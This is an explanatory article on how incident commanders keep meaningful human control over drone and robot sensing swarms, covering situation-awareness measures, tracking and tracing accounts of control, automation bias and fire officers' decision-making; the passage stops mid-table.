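# How human commanders keep control of swarms of sensing machines

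## Sensing swarms, incident command and situation awareness

A sensing swarm is a group of drones or ground robots that divide up searching, mapping or watching among themselves and report to people. Fire services, rescue agencies and armed forces are starting to use them, usually with one person or a small team in charge. This raises the question of whether the people in charge make the decisions or mostly approve ones the software has already made.

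Suppose a forest fire is moving up a hillside late on a summer afternoon. Forty drones with thermal cameras are searching the forest ahead of it for people. The incident commander, the officer responsible for the whole response, has six crews to place. The drones detect a warm shape beside a walking track north of the fire. It may be an injured walker, a deer, or a boulder still holding the day's heat. The commander has to decide whether to send a crew up the track, and a crew that goes there cannot protect the farmhouses to the west.

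### What makes the drones a swarm

In a swarm, the machines or their shared software handle the coordination, and people give tasks to the group. Forty drones flown by forty pilots who coordinate by talking to each other would not be a swarm. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, Longo (2026) defines a swarm strictly as a group with decentralised coordination, in which each drone follows fairly simple local rules that together produce complex group behaviour. For example, a rule might be to keep fifty metres from the nearest neighbour and head for ground that no drone has covered.

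Many systems called swarms are less decentralised than that. *Agentic AI Meets Edge Computing in Autonomous UAV Swarms* (2026) proposes a wildfire search system in which a ground station outlines the burning area from a satellite image, creates the points to survey and assigns them to drones. Each drone plans only its own path. *Human-Drone Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Cohorts of Collaborating Drones* (Cleland-Huang and Agrawal, 2020) describes DroneResponse, which researchers at the University of Notre Dame designed with firefighters in South Bend, Indiana. It also has a coordinating program, the hive controller, which turns a search area into routes and assigns them to drones. A commander who wants to change something can inspect and edit a central planner's plan. If the drones follow only local rules, the commander can change the goal or the rules but cannot easily foresee which drone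 will go where.

*Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a division of labour in which the person specifies an outcome and the robots' controllers translate it into interdependent actions. Cleland-Huang and Agrawal break an order down into who, what, where and how. "Who" can be the whole group, a subset such as three drones, or a single named drone. When it is the whole group, the hive software picks the drones best suited to the job. They consider naming a single drone riskier, because the commander may pick one with a low battery or one already busy with something critical. Commanders give orders through a screen. The firefighters ruled out gestures and also voice commands, which sirens, radio chatter and drone motors would drown out.

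### From a warm shape to a decision

Several steps come between detecting the warm shape on the hillside and acting on it, and people make few of the choices in those steps.

A drone's camera first has to record a person, which depends on where the drone is and how it is flying. In DroneResponse, the incident commander marks the search area and the hive controller assigns the route. The drone may set its own height and speed, flying lower and slower when visibility is poor. A program called the detector then compares the image with patterns learned from examples and gives it a score, such as 0.7 for "person". Somebody, quite possibly an engineer months earlier, set the minimum score that counts as a detection.

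Two other drones have passed the same spot. One recorded a warm patch, and the other, filming through thicker branches, recorded nothing. Another program merges the three records into one marker on a map. The marker is fused data, meaning a picture, score or map that software has combined from several sensors or machines. The first drone's live thermal video is raw data, meaning sensor output shown much as the camera recorded it. Fusion saves the commander from watching forty videos, but it also hides the fact that one drone found nothing, unless the designers chose to display conflicting records.

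A rule then determines whether the marker becomes an alert, and on whose screen. Cleland-Huang and Agrawal describe a case in which a drone detects a possible drowning victim. The drone switches itself to tracking, raises the alert and streams annotated video to the ground before anyone acts. (Annotated video is a live picture with the software's detection drawn on it, so it falls between raw and fused data.) The incident commander then confirms the sighting and passes the information to a rescue team.

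As Longo puts it, what operators see has already been filtered, fused, scored and prioritised, so decisions about display are also decisions about what an operator can notice and care about. The same is true to some degree of raw video, since a person or a system chose which of the forty feeds to show.

People can still correct the result. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) describes a mission in which an operator corrected a misidentification that would otherwise have stopped the rescue of critically injured people. The developers chose this example to illustrate their own system, so it shows that such corrections are possible but not how often operators would catch the error.

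### One commander and a handful of reporting lines

Fire commanders make decisions within the incident command system, a set of roles and reporting lines. In the United Kingdom, the National Fire Chiefs Council (NFCC) publishes the national guidance. Under its *Command roles and responsibilities*, the incident commander is the one nominated, competent and responsible person. The commander can delegate but remains accountable for health and safety at the incident.

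Incident commanders delegate mostly by dividing the incident into sectors, each under a sector commander. London Fire Brigade's *Organisation at incidents* (2024) separates operational sectors, which cover an area of ground, from functional sectors, which cover a job such as water supply. At a wildfire, sector boundaries follow things crews can see, such as landforms or a change in vegetation. When there are many sectors, an operations commander can take charge of several and report for all of them, which leaves the incident commander with one line of communication instead of, for example, four.

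The aim is to limit the commander's span of control, which *NIMS Management Characteristic*, training material from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), defines as the number of subordinates who report directly to a supervisor. FEMA gives one supervisor to five subordinates as the optimum, but only as a guideline, and its *NIMS Management* gives a working range of three to seven. London's figure is also five, but it counts lines of relatively constant communication rather than subordinates. London advises two or three lines when an incident is complex or developing fast, and allows more when it is stable. In Australia, the NSW Rural Fire Service's *Incident Ground Organisation* lets one person directly control about eight units or groups of units.

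Forty drones reporting separately would exceed all of these figures, so the swarm has to appear on an organisation chart as a single line to the person who runs it, rather like a functional sector. But London's way of counting depends on how busy the line is, so a swarm that produces an alert every half minute could take up more of the commander's span than two quiet sectors with thirty firefighters in them.

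Reports also lose detail as they move up the chain of command. A crew leader who has seen ten things might tell the sector commander three, and the sector commander might pass on one. NFCC's *Incident Command* (2016), since archived, explained that commanders may overlook risk-critical information unless they keep communication to a manageable level. Incident commanders therefore worked from filtered information long before drones, but with a fused map, software does some of the filtering. A commander can radio a sector commander and ask what they left out, but software can answer such a question only if its designers provided for it. The DroneResponse team did so for flight behaviour, and a drone can give a reason on request, such as "flying lower than normal at 10 meters due to low visibility".

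### Situation awareness and workload

To decide about the track, the commander needs situation awareness. The standard account comes from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, whose 1988 definition, quoted in a National Academies Press volume, has three levels. At level 1, perception, the commander knows that there is a warm shape by the track and that the wind now blows from the south. At level 2, comprehension, the commander understands from these facts that somebody may be lying in the fire's path. At level 3, projection, the commander predicts that the fire will reach the track in about fifty minutes and that a crew would need forty to walk in and carry a person out. A map that shows every drone and every marker helps a lot with perception but may do very little for projection.

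*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) examined fourteen systematic reviews and found that all of them used Endsley's levels. It also reports that some critics think the levels oversimplify processes that are intertwined in practice, while others place awareness in the whole system of people, tools and interfaces rather than in anyone's head. The second view has some appeal for swarms, since nobody at the scene has the entire picture. But the command system still makes one person accountable, so what that person knows is worth measuring on its own.

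The best-tested measure is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in which experimenters freeze a simulation, hide the displays and ask questions with right answers. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) used it with six experienced drone pilots, who supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. The pilots wore a mixed-reality headset that showed a miniature 3D model of the site. Each seven-minute session had three freezes. The pilots had to say how many drones had stopped working automatically (perception), why each had stopped (comprehension), and how many more would probably stop within the next minute (projection). Parallel questions covered the inspection's progress.

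On drone status, the pilots averaged 0.86 with 5 drones, 0.63 with 10 and 0.61 with 15, where 1 is a perfect score. On the progress questions, perception rose from 0.65 to 0.80 as the fleet grew from 5 to 15 drones, while comprehension fell from 0.85 to 0.58, which shows why it is useful to score the levels separately. The rise in perception may be partly an artefact, because the question asked which of five buildings had drones working on them, and "all of them" becomes a good guess with 15 drones in the air. All these averages are rough because they cover only six people.

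The simpler method is to ask people afterwards how aware they felt, usually with the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). In FleetScape, SART scores also fell as the fleet grew, from 7.67 to 6.1 to 4.83. Moens and colleagues report, however, that most studies found no significant correlation between SART and the question-based measures, and that self-ratings seem to reflect confidence and workload as much as awareness. People who did well at the task may also rate their awareness higher than it was. SAGAT detected the differences researchers expected in 85.5 per cent of 152 studies, and in 94 per cent of the 64 that used it as intended.

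Researchers cannot pause a real fire, so field trials rely on weaker measures of situation awareness. They can ask questions one at a time while the work continues, but the leading version of this method detected expected differences in only 64 per cent of cases. They can also have trained observers rate behaviour. Eye tracking is a third option, but it shows only what a person looked at, so it bears only on level 1.

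Workload, the mental and physical demand of a task on a person, is distinct from situation awareness, since a commander with little to do may still have lost track of the fire. *The challenges of entering the metaverse* lists task performance, bodily signals and self-report as the ways to measure workload. The most widely used self-report instrument with several scales, according to *Bringing usability testing to the front lines*, is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, each from 0 to 100. The performance scale runs from good to poor, so a high number always means a heavier load. The original version weighted the six scales by importance, but most researchers now skip that step and use a plain average as the overall score. Xu and colleagues instead used the ten-point Bedford scale, which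 measures workload by spare mental capacity. Their pilots' ratings rose from 4.17 with 5 drones to 6.33 with 15.

### Approving, stopping and setting limits

How much the commander needs to know, and when, depends on which choices the system leaves to people. There are three basic arrangements.

A person can approve each action, as when a drone waits for permission to start a particular task, or when no crew moves until the commander has confirmed a sighting. A person can instead supervise, letting the machines carry on unless somebody stops them. The FleetScape pilots could recall any drone or the whole fleet, and could fly one by hand while the rest continued alone. Writers on autonomous weapons often say the person is "in the loop" in the first arrangement and "on the loop" in the second. A person can also set limits in advance and let the machines act freely inside them. On the hillside,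 the limits might be a search area, a minimum height and a zone to keep clear for water-dropping aircraft.

Approval, intervention and advance limits fail in different ways. Approval becomes a formality when requests come faster than anyone can weigh them. The power to stop a swarm does little good if someone notices a problem too late, and taking over carries its own risk. Cleland-Huang and Agrawal describe a drone that crashed during the switch from software to manual control because the handset's throttle was in the wrong position. Advance limits need no attention during the rush, but they cover only what somebody foresaw. For example, if the wind turns, a search area drawn at two o'clock can be wrong by three.

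Most missions would mix all three, so it makes more sense to ask who controls a given decision than whether "the swarm" is under control. The mix can also change when the rules do not. In FleetScape, the pilots intervened by hand more often with 5 drones and relied more on the autopilot with 15, because they had run short of attention. One took over only when the autopilot could not solve a problem. Another placed waypoints before take-off, expecting trouble otherwise. It is a separate question whether any of these arrangements gives meaningful human control, which requires that the system respond to the relevant human reasons and that its actions trace back to someone who understands it and answers for it. A stop button is not enough to show that an arrangement meets these conditions.

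### The swarm operator and the incident commander

The swarm operator and the incident commander are often different people. The operator directs the drones and can recall them, while the commander sends out crews and is responsible for the whole response, including the drones. In the drowning example from DroneResponse, one person does both jobs, drawing the search area and then judging the video. That is plausible at a riverbank with a few drones and one rescue team. At the forest fire, with six crews to place, the commander would have good reason to hand the drones to someone else.

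Many experiments test only the operator. The six FleetScape pilots, five of whom held a drone licence, worked in a quiet meeting room. Their objectives were to keep the drones safe and to cover as many inspection points as possible. The study included no crews, radio traffic or farmhouses. An operator could correctly answer all of its questions about stopped drones and unfinished buildings without knowing whether a crew on the track could get out in time.

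The same caution applies to fleet sizes. Most of the professional pilots thought 5 drones realistic for actual flights, and one said that 10 would be "pushing it", but they were judging the operator's job. A commander who hears from the operator once every ten minutes may get the same short report whether the fleet has 5 drones or 40, so the size of the fleet matters less to that commander than what the operator decides to pass on.

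## What makes a commander's control meaningful

The commander at the forest fire can have a live map, a stop button and full authority over forty drones, and still have little influence on whether anybody finds the walker. The drones may be searching the wrong ground, or the commander may assume nobody is on the hillside because the map shows no one. Philosophers and lawyers have studied this problem mostly in relation to weapons. Campaigners wanted people to keep "meaningful human control" over lethal force, but for years hardly anyone said in detail what the phrase required.

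Many later writers start from the account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018). It builds on the work of the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold a person responsible for an action if the process that produced it would have responded to a strong reason to act differently and was the person's own. Someone with agoraphobia who cannot go outside to help a neighbour fails the first condition, and someone acting under brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and so arrive at two conditions for machines, tracking and tracing.

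### Tracking, and the easiest ground

Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant human reasons. A system responds to the facts if its output would change when they did. The drones would report a person if one were lying by the track, and would not if nobody were there. A good record so far does not prove this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies without error, but did so by detecting the snow in the background of the wolf pictures. A detector trained mostly on walkers on open ground could likewise score well in trials and then miss somebody under trees.

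It is harder to check whether the drones are following the commander's reasons. The commander wants them to look first where people are most likely to be, but the developers may have set the software to cover as much area per minute as possible. In an invented example, four fifths of the hillside is meadow, one fifth is a wooded gully, and the commander has grounds to think there is an 80 per cent chance that the missing walker is in the gully. The detector finds nine in ten people in the open and half of those under trees. When the drones have finished the meadows, the screen shows "80 per cent searched", but the chance that they have found the walker is only 0.2 × 0.9, or 18 per cent. Searching the gully alone, a quarter as much ground, would have given 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. A real coverage percentage could mislead a commander in the same way.

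One way to expose the fault is to change a reason behind the search and watch what the drones do. Suppose a ranger radios that four people signed the register at an upper hut. If the search changes only when somebody redraws the area by hand, the person is tracking the reason and the drones are following an instruction. That can be good enough, provided the person has time to redraw the area.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons count, which matters when the swarm operator and the incident commander are different people. At a fire, a swarm that served only the FleetScape pilots' two aims, safe drones and wide coverage, would stay out of smoke and dense trees. That would suit the operator but not the commander. A commander can also be in control and misuse that control, for example by knowingly sending the drones to watch a sawmill before they look for people.

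Tracking can also improve without better software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated cars that cannot cope with cyclists. A fire service could likewise restrict a thermal search to hours when the ground is cooler than a body.

### Tracing, and what the detector misses

Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system is in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. The term comes from cases such as drunk driving, where responsibility for a crash traces back to the decision to drink.

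The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe well-meaning programmers and commanders who fail to meet this condition. The programmers know the system's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the system.

This could happen on the hillside. If the drones finish both the meadows and the gully and report nothing, the chance they would have missed a walker who was there is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 42 per cent. An engineer who ran the trials may know the detection rate under trees, but the commander sees a fully shaded map and crosses the track off.

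Read literally, the tracing condition is too lenient for emergencies, because an engineer in an office could satisfy it alone. That engineer's knowledge helps the walker only if it reaches the fire before the commander places the crews. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do say that tracing should secure people who are able and motivated to prevent harm, not just find somebody to blame afterwards. They also argue that users have a duty to check a system before they depend on it, and designers a duty to make the check possible. For a search swarm, a sensible stricter version would require somebody at the incident to know what the detector misses in that day's conditions.

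### What the person in charge needs

Tracking and tracing describe a whole system. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts instead from the person meant to oversee it. The paper takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argues that a person can reduce it if and only if they meet four conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | How it could fail at the forest fire |
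|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | An order to search the gully again waits behind a queue of automatic tasks |
| Epistemic access | The person knows enough about the situation and about which action would help | The map marks the gully as searched and gives no warning about the trees |
| Self-control | The person can choose an action, carry it out and keep their attention on the job | The operator is in the eleventh hour of a shift |
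| Fitting intentions | The person wants to reduce the risk and gives other interests suitable weight | The operator keeps drones out of the smoke to avoid explaining a lost one |

Sterz and colleagues define moral responsibility as the first three conditions together, so a person who lacks any one of them cannot fairly take the blame, even if their job description makes them responsible.

Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to work, such as a broken stop button. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) reports that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one. The findings describe how participants felt, not how much control they had, but they suggest that an approval button that does nothing may also weaken an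 operator's sense of responsibility.

Some measures help one condition and hurt another. Holding people accountable can make them more attentive, but Sterz and colleagues note that if operators must file a report every time they overrule the software, they may stop overruling it when they expect the decision to be hard to justify. Doing two jobs can also distort a person's intentions, which is a reason for caution when one person both directs the drones and commands the incident. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on co-design workshops, links all four conditions to the design of the overseer's job, such as whether the work is stimulating enough to hold attention.

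Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately do not say how much knowledge or power is sufficient, since that varies with the setting. Without a threshold, almost any failure can be blamed afterwards on insufficient knowledge, so a fire service that wants to learn from a trial has to decide beforehand how much knowledge and power would be enough.

### What the display leaves out

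Longo applies both accounts to swarms in emergencies and concludes that meaningful control takes more than a person's presence. It depends on what operators can see, how the display presents uncertainty, whether they can challenge and override the system, and how their organisation later judges their decisions. Software can navigate, map and search without a person directing every drone, while people keep control of the mission's purpose and boundaries, classifications with moral weight, escalation and review. At the fire, a program could choose the flight paths, but a person should decide how faint a warm shape has to be before the drones may ignore it.

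Longo points out that display choices affect whom operators notice. This matters in rescue work because people indoors, under debris or out of sensor range do not appear on the map. If crews get used to treating the map as the list of people in need, being detected by the system gradually becomes a condition for being rescued.

Longo illustrates this with remote triage, in which software estimates from the air how badly hurt people are. In one experiment Longo cites, heart-rate estimates from a drone had an overall error of 14.3 beats per minute, and the method failed in a third of recordings. Movement, blood, dirt and skin tone affected the results. An operator who sees only a category and a confidence score cannot tell which of these problems applies. If the log records only that the operator approved the category, an investigator will see that a human made the decision but not how uncertain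 the estimate was.

Longo asks for displays that show uncertainty and hidden areas, and for records of the reasons available at the time. Experiments would need to test whether people decide better when they see the uncertainty. Longo's report is a narrative review from a project that develops swarms, and Longo calls the recommendations working hypotheses. Longo makes a good case for what could go wrong but does not establish how often it does.

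Some scholars would add contestability, meaning that people can challenge what a system reports or does and get a response that changes something. An operator might dispute a sensor reading or a shift in how much the drones do alone, and a community might dispute the purpose of a mission or the categories used in triage. An explanation alone doesn't make a system contestable. If a DroneResponse drone reports why it is flying low, the operator can contest the choice only if they can reject the reason and alter the flight. Longo warns that a dashboard full of scores and reasons can satisfy a formal requirement while leaving operators unable to verify or correct anything.

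People can challenge a picture only if they suspect it is wrong, a weakness of contestability that Longo lists among the open questions. If the picture shows a gully shaded as searched, the commander has no reason to doubt it. The system would need to provide some of the reasons for doubt itself, for example by marking where trees hid the ground.

### Rubber stamps and crumple zones

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, doubts an assumption behind the conditions so far, that people can oversee machines if things are arranged well enough. Green surveyed 41 policies, most of which let governments use algorithms if a person keeps some say, and compared them with research on how people behave. People often deferred to wrong outputs, and when they overruled an algorithm they often made things worse. Police in London judged a live facial recognition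 system's matches correct three times as often as they really were. Explanations did not reliably help and sometimes raised trust in wrong advice. Green concludes that requiring oversight can make a poor system look safe and shift blame from the agency's leaders to frontline staff. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* adds that a person's involvement guarantees little when machines work at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities.

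Some evidence supports human oversight. Green cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and Sterz and colleagues describe the research as mixed. Green would keep human oversight but require an agency to show, before it adopts a system, that its planned form of oversight works, and then to obtain public approval. A fire service could meet the first requirement by testing its operators with the swarm before buying it.

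Green's objection also applies to search swarms, and in one respect it is stronger. Somebody has to look at the video when the drones report a possible casualty, but there is usually nothing to approve when they report none. Researchers who study automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output without the checking it needs, distinguish following wrong advice from failing to act because no alert came. A confirmation button does nothing to prevent the second error, which would leave the walker in the gully.

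*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human operator tends to take the blame for a failure they had limited control over. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. More than a third of the core's uranium melted, and newspapers reported human error.

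This case is closer to a search swarm than most examples from the weapons debate, because the operators' main problem was a false picture of what was happening. Elish accepts that their actions made the accident worse, but objects that the headlines left out the people who designed the control room and the managers who had put off repairs. An inquiry into why a swarm missed a walker could also overlook designers and managers unless the record includes what the commander's map showed at the time.

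### From weapons to searching

Unlike a weapon that strikes the wrong target, a search swarm usually does harm indirectly, when someone makes a decision based on what it missed or misreported. *The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019) covers unarmed swarms partly because their information can lead to deadly engagements or accidents. But some arguments about controlling weapons are weaker when applied to swarms that only observe.

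In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Ekelhof argues that the person at the controls never had much control. The example is an F-16 pilot bombing a military compound through thick cloud. Intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have already approved the target. The pilot flies to the right area and presses the release when the computer indicates the moment, without seeing the compound. Ekelhof thinks it more useful to ask how the whole organisation ensures control over the critical decisions than whether the pilot has it.

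Fire services similarly spread control through sectors and delegated tasks, so it would be unreasonable to demand that the commander personally understand every drone. But other people had checked the pilot's target before take-off, whereas the swarm has only just found the warm shape by the track, so nobody has checked it. An organisation can check the detector, the procedures and the training in advance. Spreading control also makes it easier for each person to assume that somebody else knows the limits, which is how the tracing condition fails.

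A second argument concerns live supervision. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) defends the use of some weapons that nobody can guide or recall after launch. He argues that if a person decides to deploy such a weapon and sets firm limits on its targets and use, it extends that person's will and is under meaningful control throughout. He compares it to an office thermostat that adjusts itself to its owner's comfort. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room and makes a visiting colleague with a medical condition ill. The thermostat did not respond to the moral reason for keeping the room warm, but Wood maintains that it was under control and that the owner was at fault for forgetting the visitor. He counts this against the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that the thermostat did track the one reason its owner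 gave it, and that they never claimed control would make up for forgetfulness.

Wood's argument is useful for drones that lose their radio link behind a ridge, because the commander can then control them only through instructions given in advance. But many limits on a weapon are prohibitions, and search drones can obey every prohibition and still find nobody. The commander would also have to tell the drones what to do, such as to search the gully before the meadows, make two passes under trees, and list the unsearched ground by six o'clock. The commander also cannot learn from advance instructions what the detector failed to pick up.

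Who writes the instructions also matters. Verbruggen contrasts two American air-defence systems. Commanders of Aegis, a naval system, write rules for each mission, while operators of Patriot, a land-based one, choose from ready-made modes. She reports one view that Aegis captures the commander's intent, while Patriot captures the intent of its designers and testers. A swarm with three preset search patterns would be closer to Patriot, even if a commander chose among them.

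### Trying to measure it

Few people have tried to measure any of this for firefighting. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024) describes a focus group on the problem with five experts who had published on meaningful human control: two computer scientists, an engineer, a lawyer and a human-factors specialist. They met online for about an hour and a half and responded to six deliberately provocative statements.

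The robot under discussion explores a burning building, hands morally sensitive decisions to its operator and makes the rest itself. The danger is that it treats a sensitive decision as routine. This error counts as a hit if the operator notices and steps in, and as a miss otherwise. Stepping in when the robot was right is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of these errors that the operator catches, and the true discovery rate is the share of interventions that were needed. An operator who catches eight of ten errors but also steps in needlessly twelve times has a hit rate of 80 per cent and a true discovery rate of 40 per cent.

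Verhagen and colleagues include both the hit rate and the false alarm rate in their proposed measure of performance. Two of the experts thought that the hit rate matters for meaningful control and that false alarms hardly do. That may hold for one robot, but with forty drones, twelve needless interventions could use up the attention the operator needs for the next real error.

All five experts agreed that misses caused by overload show a lack of control. One explained that an overloaded operator has more responsibility than capacity. If the operator did not realise a decision was sensitive, the experts wanted to know why, because the design might be at fault. They also warned that one good or bad outcome proves little.

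For the tracing condition, most of the group saw value in the existing cascade approach. Assessors use a six-point scale to score the level of operational control, how involved the operator is, how well the operator can understand and interact with the robot, and how well the operator understands their moral responsibility for it. No running score can be higher than the one before, so a single weakness pulls down the final score. Verhagen and colleagues compare an overloaded operator, whose running scores are 3, 3, 0 and 0, with an inexperienced one at 3, 3, 2 and 2. The overloaded operator has the lower final score but may be easier to help, because the whole drop could come from one problem, too little capacity to interact with the robot. The experts therefore preferred to see every score. They also opposed a pass mark, since the scores are subjective.

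Verhagen and colleagues then propose a fuller method, in which researchers would run several simulations and pause each at random to ask the operators SAGAT questions about the situation and the robot. They would also count hits and misses, compare the outcomes with firefighting guidelines, and interview the operators about the reasons for their misses.

This is a reasoned proposal that has not yet been tested with operators. It comes from one meeting of experts on the concept, and one researcher coded the transcript, a choice that Verhagen and colleagues defend as suited to a specialised subject. The proposal also covers only one robot with one operator. With a swarm, somebody would have to question the incident commander as well.

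### Tests for a search swarm

The experts' objection to pass marks applies to subjective scores. It is weaker for things observers can count or time, as long as the organisers set the standard before the trial. An exercise or incident review could check the following.

- Give the commander a new reason to search somewhere else, such as the names in the hut register. The arrangement fails if the drones' priorities do not change in time to matter, whether by software or by hand.
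- Hide volunteers or heated dummies in easy and difficult ground, and compare the order of the search with where the commander thought people were likeliest to be.
- Ask the people at the scene what the detector misses in the day's conditions, and compare their answers with the results for the hidden volunteers. If nobody comes close, the tracing condition has failed where it matters.
- Time an order to stop or redirect the drones, from the moment the problem appears on a screen to the moment the drones change course.
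- Plant errors, including ground wrongly marked as searched, and count how many the operator and the commander catch at the busiest point of the exercise.
- Have someone dispute a marker or a route. The challenge should lead to a second look or a changed plan, and the log should keep the reason for it.
- Afterwards, reconstruct what each person could see when they made a key decision. A log that holds only their approvals is not enough.

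## How incident commanders make decisions

A commander at a forest fire is already making decisions about crews, roads and farmhouses when the swarm reports a warm shape by the track. How commanders think at such moments partly determines whether the report helps. Researchers have studied this since the 1980s through interviews, recordings, simulations and accounts of disasters, but nearly always with commanders who were directing people and had no drones.

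### Recognising the situation

The psychologist Gary Klein set out to learn how fire officers choose between options under pressure. According to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025), the first fire chief Klein interviewed said "I don't make decisions" and claimed to just follow protocol.

Other officers saw their work in much the same way. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 officers with an average of 23 years' experience about 32 difficult incidents. The officers described each incident from beginning to end. The interviewers then drew up a timeline and asked what else the officer could have done at each point. They found 156 decision points, where at least two courses of action were open. Often the officer could not name an alternative, and the interviewers had to ask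 what a foolish novice might have tried.

At 127 of the 156 decision points, the officers recognised the kind of situation they faced and knew from that what to do. They compared options at 18 points and had to invent an option at 11. They made about 78 per cent of the decisions in less than a minute. Klein and colleagues built the recognition-primed decision model from these interviews.

1. The commander notices cues, such as the colour of the smoke and the type of building, and matches them to a pattern learned from many earlier fires.
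2. The pattern supplies an explanation of what is going on, an expectation of what should happen next and a typical first action, often with a second one behind it.
3. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out the first action and looks for what could go wrong.
4. The commander then carries it out, adjusts it, or drops it and considers the next one.
5. If events do not match the expectation, the commander reassesses the situation.

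One officer arrived at a highway overpass where a semi-conscious woman hung face down from the supports of a road sign, held by two firefighters. He first considered the standard rescue harness, but it fastens from the front. He imagined turning her over to attach it, saw that this would endanger her and the crew, and rejected the harness. A second standard device had the same problem. He then remembered the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fastens from behind, and sent for it. He decided all this in less than a minute. But the belt was made for people in thick coats, and she slipped through it into the arms of a ladder crew below. He thought only afterwards of tying a rope to her wrists, which would have been simpler.

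The officer tested one option at a time until he found one that seemed workable, and never compared two side by side. A commander who thinks like this would probably get little from a swarm display that ranked six possible responses. A display would be more useful if it helped them test the response they already have in mind, for example by showing how long a crew would need on the track and where the fire is likely to be by then.

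A commander's expectations matter as much as their actions. In another case, an officer led a crew into a burning house and aimed water at flames in the back. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was very hot and strangely quiet. He didn't know what was wrong, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the heat, the quiet and the water's weak effect together did not fit an ordinary house fire.

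A flame symbol on a map would have given him none of those cues. A map can also lose information about timing. At a plastics factory, an officer expected the smoke to turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds if the hoses were hitting the source of the fire. When it didn't, he concluded that the fire was burning further inside. He could not have made that check from a map that drones updated every two minutes.

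The study relied on officers describing their thinking from memory, sometimes years later, and people may remember a decision as more immediate than it was. The interviewers tried to allow for this by asking about deliberate comparison first. They did not formally check whether different coders would classify the same decision the same way, and they did not study whether the officers' decisions were right. The pattern also weakened when the incident was unfamiliar. At an oil pumping station that burned for nearly a week, the officers compared options much more often, almost always in groups.

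### What speed costs

Later work has questioned how far experts can rely on recognition. Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, compared how 20 chess grandmasters played when they averaged three minutes per move and when they averaged 7.5 seconds. In the fast games, the share of moves that a chess program judged to be errors rose from 20 to 27 per cent, and the errors were larger. On a measure combining the frequency and size of errors, 18 of the 20 players did worse in the fast games. The shorter time should have made little difference if expertise were mainly fast recognition.

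Unlike a chess player, who can see the whole board, a fire commander cannot see the whole fire and has more to lose by waiting. Klein's model also allows for deliberation, when the commander imagines the action. Still, the chess results are a good reason not to assume that an experienced person's quick decision is sound. If drones give a commander five minutes' warning that the fire will reach the track, some of that time may be better spent thinking than reading more reports.

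Commanders do not always plan when they have time to. Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey recorded UK commanders at real incidents for *An investigation of operational decision making in situ* (2015). The commanders most often went straight from assessing the situation to acting, without an explicit plan, although national guidance had assumed they would plan first.

This matters more with a swarm. A crew leader who has worked with a commander for years may guess the plan from a short order. But a swarm operator can set the search to match the commander's reasons only if the commander has stated them, and planning software cannot infer them at all. If nobody passes the reasons on, the drones could fail the tracking condition.

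In *Goal-oriented training affects decision-making processes* (2015), Cohen-Hatton and Honey taught commanders to ask what they wanted to achieve, what they expected to happen and whether the benefit justified the risk. These commanders made explicit plans more often than those with standard training, and they did not respond more slowly. A fire service could use the same questions to brief a swarm operator. For example, "Search the gully first because the walker was heading for the upper hut" includes a reason that can help the operator decide what to do next if the drones find the hut empty.

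### When to leave the procedure

Some reports from a swarm will call for a response that standard procedure does not cover. In the United Kingdom, commanders may depart from procedure to save life, to stop an incident escalating, or when doing nothing might lead other people to put themselves in danger. *Decision Making Within and Outside Standard Operating Procedures* (Butler, Bowers and colleagues, 2021) tested whether commanders use this discretion when the guidance allows it.

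Forty-three commanders from 15 services each handled two simulated incidents. In one, five children had fallen down a remote sinkhole. The procedure was to wait for a specialist rope team, but the danger to life allowed the commander to act sooner, for instance by lowering a firefighter with equipment that could not pull them back up. The other was a contained fire in a high-rise flat with nobody at risk. The procedure required a second hose crew to protect the first, and nothing justified going in without it.

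| Where the commander departed from procedure | Commanders |
|---|---|
| Only at the sinkhole, as the guidance intends | 5 |
| Only at the flat fire | 18 |
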